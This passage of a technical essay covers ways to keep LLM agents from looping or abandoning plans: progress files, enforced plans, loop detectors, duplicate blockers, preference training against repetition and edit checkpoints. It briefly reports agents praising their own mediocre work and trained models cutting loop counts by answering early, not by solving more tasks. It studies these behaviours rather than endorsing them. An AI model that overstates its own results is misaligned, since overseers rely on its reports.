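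*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes, but does not run, a related pair of tests for the failures that Hägele and colleagues collected. The first puts the relevant information back into the context just before the bad decision. The second gives the model a way to ask for more information. The post predicts that these changes would fix most of the failures, and it attributes any that remain to flaws in the model's values. That attribution is premature, because copying and noisy choices could also cause failures that remain after both changes.

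## Written plans, task lists and other ways of holding an agent to a decision

Keeping an agent on one approach should stop it from switching, whether the cause is circular preferences or replanning at every step. A developer can therefore use a commitment device without first finding out which is the cause. But most of these devices in current software are weak, because they put a plan where the model can read it and the model still chooses every action.

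### From a reminder to a constraint

Suppose the agent with the date bug has settled on the date library. Its scaffold could hold it to that choice in several ways, from weakest to strongest:

| Device | What the scaffold does | How the agent can still drop the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plan written once | Puts the plan into the context at the start | Ignores it, or loses it when the scaffold compresses the history |
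| Repeated reminder | Inserts the plan again every few steps | Ignores it |
| Progress file | Saves the plan and the finished steps outside the context | Doesn't open the file, or rewrites it |
| Enforced plan | Blocks actions that don't fit the plan | Only by whatever rule the software has for changing plans |

A progress file is a weak constraint if the agent can edit it freely. According to notes on a talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026), a scaffold that Anthropic described in November 2025 stored the list of features to build as JSON, a rigid data format, because Anthropic's models were less likely to overwrite the list in that format.

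### What Codex and Claude Code do

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) describes a progress file for Codex. The file has to contain everything a newcomer would need to continue the work, because a model that starts with an empty context has no other information about it. One part lists finished and unfinished steps, and another records each decision with its reason. If the agent changes course, it has to write down why. The template also asks for steps that are safe to run more than once, so repeating one wastes time but does no damage. OpenAI reports that a very similar file enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt.

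A developer at PhotoStructure found that summaries of past sessions left out the approaches the agent had rejected and why it had rejected them. Writing down the reasons during the work avoids this problem.

Codex also has a simpler tool, `update_plan`, which the model uses to keep a list of steps and their status. When Codex compresses the history, it includes the list so that the agent doesn't repeat finished steps. But *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI turned the tool off by default on 31 August 2026. Developers who tracked tasks in other software, such as Jira, had found that the model sometimes updated both lists and sometimes only one, until the two disagreed.

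Codex's Goal mode stores an objective instead of a list of steps. The text of the goal is both the starting prompt and the test of whether the task is finished. The goal specifies when the agent should stop but not which approach it should take, so the agent could alternate between two approaches without departing from its goal.

Claude Code has also moved away from task lists. They were still on by default in May 2026, but by November Anthropic provided them by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer ones "track multi-step work without a written todo list". When the list is on, the model marks each item as pending, in progress or completed, and deletes items it no longer needs. Anthropic's documentation includes no measurements, so it isn't clear how much the list helped older models or how well newer ones do without it.

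A 2026 engineering post by Anthropic describes a stricter arrangement for building whole applications. One agent writes a specification, a second builds it one feature at a time, and a third tests the result. Before each round of work, the builder and the tester agree on a written contract that defines what will count as finished. One of these contracts had 27 criteria. The tester then grades the work, and if any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the builder has to try again.

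This arrangement holds the agent to a result but lets it choose how to get there. The developer kept technical detail out of the specification because any mistake in it would carry over into everything built on it. The arrangement cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a working game, which the single agent did not. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the developer dropped the feature-by-feature structure, expecting the newer model to manage without it.

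### How long a plan affects the model

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how much a plan in the context changes the model's internal computation. They had Llama-3.1-70B write a step-by-step plan early in each of 80 household tasks from ALFWorld and then carry on. Afterwards they replayed the same actions and observations to the model without the plan or the request for it, and compared the two versions before each action:

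contrast = 1 − cos(h_with, h_without)

Here h is the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes just before the model starts to write. The contrast is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Averaged over 15 layers, the contrast was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second.

The replay keeps what the model wrote and did at its first step, which already reflected the plan, so this result need not mean that the model forgot the plan very quickly. Suppose the plan is to go to the fridge, take an apple and heat it. Once the agent has gone to the fridge and written that it is looking for an apple, the model can infer the same next move from either version of the history. The plan may still matter, but the model can now get much of the same information from its own recent steps.

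The two versions also differ in length, which could affect the contrast by itself. In a small trial with Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it acts, the contrast instead grew over the run, to about 0.13.

Mehta and Datta also looked at 31 runs that a judge model had rated as departing from the plan. On average, the contrast fell below 0.05 about four and a half steps before the first departure. This doesn't show that the plan's fading influence caused the departures, because a quantity that tends to fall during a run will often cross a low threshold before a later event.

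A separate experiment tested what happens when a scaffold actually deletes old messages. Each row covers 30 household tasks with five runs per task:

| What the scaffold keeps | Runs solved, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Full history | 85 (56.7%) |
| Instructions and the four latest messages | 33 (22.0%) |
| The same, plus the plan | 31 (20.7%) |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 37 (24.7%) |

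Keeping the plan did not make up for the lost history. A plan lists what to do but doesn't record which steps the agent has finished or which cupboards it has found empty, so an agent with only a plan may not know where to resume. The researchers no longer have the results for each task and can't calculate margins of error, so we can conclude little from the small differences between the last three rows.

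In another test on 30 tasks, repeatedly inserting the plan again changed the number of tasks solved by at most one.

### How closely coding agents follow a plan

Reminders worked better in a much larger study of coding agents. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs by four models in SWE-agent. SWE-agent's standard instructions tell the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and check the patch. The study also tested removing this plan, leaving out or adding steps, changing their order, and repeating the plan every five steps.

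They score how well an agent follows the plan by combining three numbers:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run. Order is the share of planned phases that first appear in the right sequence. Fidelity drops below 1 if the agent does kinds of work that aren't in the plan. An agent that reads the code, patches it and submits scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives a compliance of 0.63.

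Order depends only on when each phase first appears, so an agent that patches and tests forty times can still get a perfect score. Compliance had a very weak positive correlation with the number of loops in a run, so the agents that followed this plan more closely didn't loop less.

All four models solved fewer bugs without the plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini lost little, because they mostly went through the same phases anyway. Reminders of the plan every five steps raised all four models' success rates. But compliance with the plan improved only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others, so reminders may help in ways the compliance score doesn't measure. For example, Liu and colleagues say the reminders kept agents from wandering into unrelated directories.

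They also conclude that a bad plan is worse than none. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently, and solved fewer of them, with a plan that left out the reproduction step than with no plan. The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is less clear because much of its decline came from failing to operate the scaffold. It wrote malformed tool calls in 349 cases when the plan left out reproduction.

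### When software holds the plan

A model can ignore any of these reminders. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tested an agent in which ordinary code stores the plan and the model can only submit proposals. The agent plays games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose rules players have to discover. Its abandonment score was 0.00 with the plan store on, meaning it never departed from the plan, and 1.00 with the store off.

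Each condition had only three runs, all on one game. In the condition without the store, one run never produced a plan to compare with, so the 1.00 is based on only two runs. The agent completed no level in any of the project's 52 runs, so there is no evidence that keeping to the plan helped it win.

The result also follows partly from the experiment's design. When the store is off, the software still calculates the plan the full system would have adopted but doesn't show it to the agent. A score of 1.00 therefore means the agent did not act on a plan it couldn't see. A better test of commitment would leave the plan in the model's context and remove only the enforcement.

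Enforcement could still be useful because it gives an agent much of the benefit of resolute choice. The software removes the other options, so the model does not have to act against its current preference.

### Taking finished steps off the list

A stored plan can cause an agent to repeat work if finished items stay on it. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a memory for things an agent should do later, such as calling an insurance desk at a set time. Each entry has a goal, an optional condition for acting, a note of whether the task recurs, and links to the messages it came from. The software removes a one-off entry once the agent has acted on it.

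The researchers tested this on a simulated week with 80 decision steps. When they stopped the software from removing finished entries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both took more actions that weren't due. The test is small, since with the complete system Sonnet made about eight such mistakes and Haiku about six. But the effect is plausible, and psychologists have found that people also sometimes repeat planned actions they have already done.

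Cancelled plans cause a similar problem. In one example, an instruction cancelled a call to the insurance desk, but two other memory systems kept the entry, and one later proposed making the call anyway.

A coding agent can act on a list entry without finishing the work. If an edit fails silently and the software has already ticked it off, the agent may never return to it. If the edit succeeds but the software leaves it on the list, the agent may make it again, much as Cursor's model reapplied edits that were already in place. It is safer to remove an item only after a check, such as reading the file back.

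Keeping the evidence for each entry also mattered. Haiku's score fell by 8.45 points out of 100 when the software gave it the most recent messages instead of the ones linked to each entry. The score fell by only 1.91 points when the software discarded all pending entries at every new event.

### When to reopen a plan

An agent will sometimes stick to a plan that is wrong. In the SWE-agent study, there were 96 cases across the four models where a model failed to fix a bug with the standard plan but fixed it without one. Only 31 of these remained after the researchers accounted for random variation between runs. When they read such cases, they found a common pattern. The model followed the plan's instruction to write a test that reproduced the bug, but the test was faulty, and the model then patched the code repeatedly without getting the test to pass. Without the plan, the same model skipped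 the test and wrote a correct patch.

Liu and colleagues point out that some of these fixes may have come from the models' training data. But in the runs with the plan, sticking to a faulty test caused the kind of loop that a plan should prevent.

An agent therefore needs a rule for when to reopen its plan. The rule should limit this to specific events, such as a failed test or a used-up allowance of steps, so that the agent doesn't return to replanning at every step. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a similar trigger for advice in *M-Plan*, where the scaffold gives the agent a hint only when it gets stuck or tries an invalid action. OpenAI's plan template includes the conditions for keeping or discarding a prototype, which the agent can write down before it has invested much work.

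Anthropic's post describes a website-design system in which the agent had to decide after each evaluation whether to refine its design or start on a completely different one. For a museum site, it had a polished page by the ninth round, then scrapped it in the tenth and built a three-dimensional gallery, which impressed the developer. But the developer also regularly preferred a middle version to the final one, so a scaffold that allows such changes should keep the old versions.

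The agent shouldn't be the only judge of whether its plan is working. In the same post, the developer reports that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and that it was easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical.

A trigger alone isn't enough, because the same failure can occur twice. In the worked example, the regular expression failed the same test twice, and the agent learned nothing new from the second failure about the library it had already abandoned. The rule should let an agent return to an abandoned approach only if it can name something it has learned since abandoning it. Asking only for a reason, as Codex's original `update_plan` instructions did in *Initial planning tool (#1753)*, is weaker, because a model can write a plausible reason using only old facts.

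The rule also has to count the cost of switching. Let r_current be the estimated number of steps left on the current approach, r_new the estimated number on the alternative, k the cost of switching and m a safety margin for errors in the estimates. The agent should switch only if

r_new + k + m < r_current

Suppose both approaches need ten more steps and switching takes one extra step. The agent's estimate of the difference between them is correct on average but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two steps. If the agent switches whenever the estimated saving exceeds the one extra step, it will switch needlessly at about 31% of reviews. If it requires a margin of three steps beyond that, it will do so at about 2%.

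The margin matters most early on, before finished steps give the current approach a clear lead. It sometimes keeps the agent on a slightly slower approach, but if the agent's estimates are accurate, a margin of three adds at most three steps.

### Which loops these devices can stop

Commitment devices suit an agent that abandons a workable approach even though its record is intact, which is the kind of needless reconsideration Bratman warns against. An enforced plan would also stop an agent with circular preferences from cycling through its options, but it wouldn't change those preferences, so the agent could start switching again whenever the software let it choose.

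A plan helps an agent that has lost its history only if a record of the finished steps and their results survives with it. Even then the agent may not use the record, since ledgers of past actions did little to reduce looping in runs where the history had been compressed.

Plans do little to stop an agent from copying its earlier text. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it would drop `sudo`, then sent the same command again. Software that held the agent to its chosen approach would probably have allowed the command, because the agent was still working on the right step.

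Holding an agent to a plan can make looping worse if the task is flawed. For example, an agent that has to make two contradictory tests pass will keep trying for as long as its plan requires, unless the plan also lets it report that the task is impossible.

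## Loop detectors, saved checkpoints and training against repetition

Many scaffolds include a loop detector for loops that a plan can't stop. This small program compares each new action with earlier ones and intervenes when it finds too many matches.

### What a detector counts

The rules in OpenHands' *agent stuck detector* are fairly typical. The detector labels an agent stuck when the same action returns the same observation four times in a row, or when the same action ends in an error three times in a row. It also detects an agent that sends three messages in a row without doing anything, and one that alternates between two steps. The documentation sets the threshold for alternation at six cycles, but a 2025 copy of the OpenHands code checks only whether the last six steps follow the pattern A, B, A, B, A, B. Developers can change the thresholds. In OpenHands, "stuck" is a final state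 that ends the run.

Two actions match only if the tool, its input and the model's written thought are the same. An agent that sends the same command four times, each with a different thought, could therefore avoid triggering the first rule.

The detector in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) turns each call's tool name and arguments into a short fingerprint and compares it with those of the last 20 calls, so it can catch repeats that have other work in between. The fingerprint leaves out both the agent's thought and the call's result. If an agent edits the date parser and runs the same test after each edit, the test calls have matching fingerprints even though the agent is working normally.

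OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* avoids that problem by blocking a repeated call only if the results are identical too. It warns after 10 repeats and blocks after 20. This check is off by default because the most capable models rarely need it. A second check, on by default, covers the first three calls after the scaffold compresses an overfull history, and ends the run if all three are the same call with the same result. The timing suits loops caused by lost history, but the check doesn't restore that history.

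### Loops that detectors miss

OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models, lists blind spots in its *doom loop detection*. The detector misses repeated calls if each one contains a new timestamp, but developers can fix this by choosing which inputs to compare. It also misses an agent that keeps expressing the same idea in different words, and that problem has no such simple fix.

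Slow cycles are even harder to detect. *CANDID* (2026), a method for agents that operate a computer, looks for repeating patterns of two to four actions, but its main experiments use a window of only five recent actions. If our agent spends ten steps on the regular expression and ten on the date library, that window can't include both the switch away from an approach and the switch back to it. A longer window wouldn't help if the agent writes new code each time.

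Looser matching can catch more of these loops, but it may also interrupt useful work. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes a detector that flags stretches of roughly similar behaviour even when the actions differ. Chen and colleagues found near-duplicate calls, such as calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments, in 75.7% of Qwen3-8B's full-history runs. Those runs were less likely to fail than the others, with 0.68 times the odds of failure.

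A detector of cycling between approaches would have to identify which approach each action belongs to and determine whether the agent has learned anything since it last left that approach. A model could judge this. *CANDID* already asks the model that proposed the repetitive action to confirm a suspected loop, though it withholds the rule's evidence to avoid swaying the answer.

### Reminding, stopping and blocking

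The simplest response to a detected loop is to send the model a reminder. In *RADAgent* (2026), which runs a genetic-sequencing pipeline, a reminder ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. Those cases came from just six sessions and were easy in a sense, because the model had usually finished but repeated a tool call instead of recognising this. The reminder made it write its summary.

Reminders had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B in Chen and colleagues' tests, where the agent still had work to do. It took 14.85 steps per task with reminders and 15.00 without. Ending the run when the detector fired cut this to 13.08 steps, but the success rate fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. Part of that drop could be chance, since the researchers ran this version only once on 300 tasks. Some loss is still expected, because about 15% of this model's looping runs go on to succeed.

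The wording of a reminder may also matter. One of the messages in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* prompts the agent to consider "a materially different next step". That is good advice if the agent's approach is hopeless, but an agent that has the right approach and mistyped a command might respond by abandoning the approach, which would replace repetition with unnecessary switching.

OpenRouter also lets developers hand a stuck agent to a stronger model for one turn. This probably works better early. The stronger reasoning model that found its student's error at the first contradiction got stuck itself when it took over after many rounds of looping.

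Chen and colleagues tested a stricter control, a duplicate blocker. It stops any call the agent has already made from running again and returns the earlier result with a warning. The share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 5.7%, counting only the calls that ran.

The blocker hardly changed the agent's own behaviour. The agent proposed a call it had already executed in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker on and 69.8% with it off. It also used slightly more text per task with the blocker on, because the model still has to write each call before the software can refuse it. The success rate stayed at about 25%. Gumaan's ban on repeated strings also left success unchanged.

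A blocker can also block calls that the agent needs. The only way to find out whether a call's result has changed is to run it, and about 30% of the untrained agent's repeated calls returned something new. A blocker this strict would stop our coding agent from rerunning the tests after an edit and show it the old failure instead.

### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues' main method, DeLoop, changes the model instead. It builds training examples from the agent's own runs:

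1. Run the agent on training tasks and find every exact repeat, which the method calls a looping action.
2. Look later in the same run for the first action that is neither a looping action nor the same call. If there isn't one, discard the case.
3. Pair the two actions with the history that came just before the looping action.
4. Train the model to prefer the later action to the looping one, given that history.

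In the server-counting task, the repeated search becomes the rejected action, and the agent's later marking of the server as visited becomes the preferred one. The method doesn't require knowing whether the run succeeded, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from failed runs.

The training itself uses direct preference optimization, a standard way to teach a model from pairs of better and worse answers. It minimises

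loss = −log σ(β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

Δ is how much the log-probability of an action has risen since training began, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, here 0.05, scales the difference between the two actions' Δ values. The loss falls as this difference grows, whether because one action becomes more likely or because the other becomes less likely.

The model learned mainly what to avoid. In one training run, the average log-probability of the rejected action fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the preferred action fell only from −44.0 to −51.1. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate the preferred actions, it still looped in 37.7% of tasks.

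They trained five models this way and tested them with compressed histories:

| Model | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |

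For Qwen3-8B, looping actions fell from 22.3% to 4.1% of the steps that runs reached between the sixth and the tenth. Looping therefore fell not only because shorter runs have fewer chances to loop.

The method also reduces reasonable repetition. At points where repeating a call made sense because it had returned something different before, the untrained Qwen3-8B repeated it 51.7% of the time and the trained one 36.1%. The trained model also made the probed calls less often when it had never made them before, so it learned partly to use its record and partly to avoid certain calls in general.

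These results also provide little evidence about switching between approaches. The researchers' closest measure was how often an agent changed a call's arguments from A to B and back within three calls. This pattern made up only 0.3% of actions before training.

### Why fewer loops need not mean more success

An agent can stop looping by giving up sooner. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B's next action before and after training at 250 points where it had looped. The share of looping actions fell from 15.6% to 6.0%, but the model chose the recorded better action no more often. Instead, the share of final answers rose from 3.6% to 24.0%.

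Answering early did no visible harm. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained model answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1% of those runs, the same share as the untrained model solved in 13 steps. The extra steps were wasted, but they didn't cause the failures, since the agent presumably couldn't solve those tasks either way.

With harder training, at a higher learning rate, Qwen3-8B looped in just 0.7% of tasks, but its success rate fell to 19.3%. It took an average of 1.6 steps, too few to loop much or to do much work.

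A short calculation explains the limit. Suppose that every action after compression has at least a probability δ of being a repeat, because the context doesn't show clearly what the agent has done. If the agent is to make at most ε repeats per task on average, then

average number of actions after compression ≤ ε/δ

If δ is 0.1 and the target is half a repeat per task, the agent can take only five actions per task. To do more work without more repeats, it has to get better at telling new actions from ones it has already taken.

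Success can also rise while looping stays the same or gets worse. Raising the temperature to 0.7 increased Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 63.3% and its success to 29.3%. Training the model only on pairs from other kinds of tasks left the loop rate at 55.3% but raised success to 31.3%, the highest of any compressed version in the main tests. Most of these results come from single runs, so the exact order of the methods isn't reliable, but loop rate is a poor stand-in for success.

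The larger models gained more, perhaps because they could use the steps they saved. Compression had lowered Qwen3-32B's success rate by about 9 points, and training recovered 7.1 of them. But fewer loops can't fully explain the gains. When trained on the 8B model's pairs, Qwen3-14B looped even less, in 9.3% of tasks, yet it solved 44.3%, slightly fewer than before training. Training on its own pairs had raised its success rate to 52.3%.

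### Saving every edit

None of this helps an agent that writes a correct fix and then overwrites it, because the overwriting edit needn't repeat anything. A checkpoint can help. The scaffold saves the code after each edit and can restore an earlier version if a later one turns out worse.

Kim and colleagues tested a version that also runs the project's tests after each edit and freezes any edit that passes. Their evidence is the five destroyed patches that matched the reference fix. All five pass the full test suite, so a checkpoint with access to those tests would have saved them.

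The researchers checked saved patches and did not test agents working with checkpoints. They used the reference fix to find the five patches, and a patch identical to the reference should pass. A bigger problem is that agents in SWE-bench don't get the tests that expose the bug, which come from the developers' own fix. The project's older tests usually pass with the bug still in place, so a rule that freezes the first passing edit could freeze one that fixes nothing.

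The possible gain also looks small. If the 25 nearly identical patches would all pass too, checkpoints would have rescued 30 of 3,500 SWE-Agent runs, about 0.9%. The true figure could be higher, since this count leaves out correct fixes that look different from the reference. Running the tests after every relevant edit would also require 10 to 40 times as many test runs.

In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues used agreement between models instead of the reference fix to identify relevant files. They recorded which files six other models had opened for each bug. When GPT-5 opened a file that at least three of them had opened, the software told it that the file was relevant. GPT-5's success rate rose from 66.0% to 69.0% of 500 bugs. It solved 39 bugs that it had previously failed and failed 24 that it had previously solved.

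If the messages made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). The result is encouraging but could be chance. Only about half of the files that three models agreed on were in the reference fix, so some messages probably sent GPT-5 to the wrong place. Requiring five models to agree would raise that share to about three-quarters, but the signal would cover fewer bugs.

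Agreement of this kind shows where to edit, but it doesn't show which of two versions of the same file to keep. Saving versions is easy, and choosing between them is the unsolved part of checkpointing.

An agent's own tests are the obvious way to choose among saved versions, but they must reject most of the wrong ones. Suppose an agent has saved eight versions, one of them correct, and its test passes the correct version 95% of the time. If each wrong version independently has a 30% chance of passing, and the scaffold picks at random among those that pass, it will choose the correct one about 37% of the time. If each wrong version has only a 5% chance of passing, the figure rises to about 80%. Real tests may do worse, because an agent that has misunderstood the bug can repeat the misunderstanding in both its patch and its test.

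Asking the model to choose has its own risk, since models given code without tests often reported bugs in correct programs.

### Remedies and the causes they act on

Several of these remedies limit the damage from a loop without acting on its cause:

| Remedy | Cause it acts on | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Loop detector that reminds or stops the agent | None directly | Loops in new words and slow cycles |
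| Duplicate blocker | None, it only stops the call from running | The agent keeps proposing the call |
| Accurate record kept through compression | Forgetting | The agent may not use the record |
| Failed call described instead of quoted | Copied text | The model may work out the same call again |
| Training on the agent's own loops | Copying and poor use of the record, probably | Switching between approaches |
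| Enforced plan with a rule for switching | Replanning without commitment | Circular preferences, which it only holds in check |
| Repaired tool, test or stopping rule | Task or software fault | Loops that start in the model |
| Checkpoint after each edit | None, it only limits lost work | Which version to keep |
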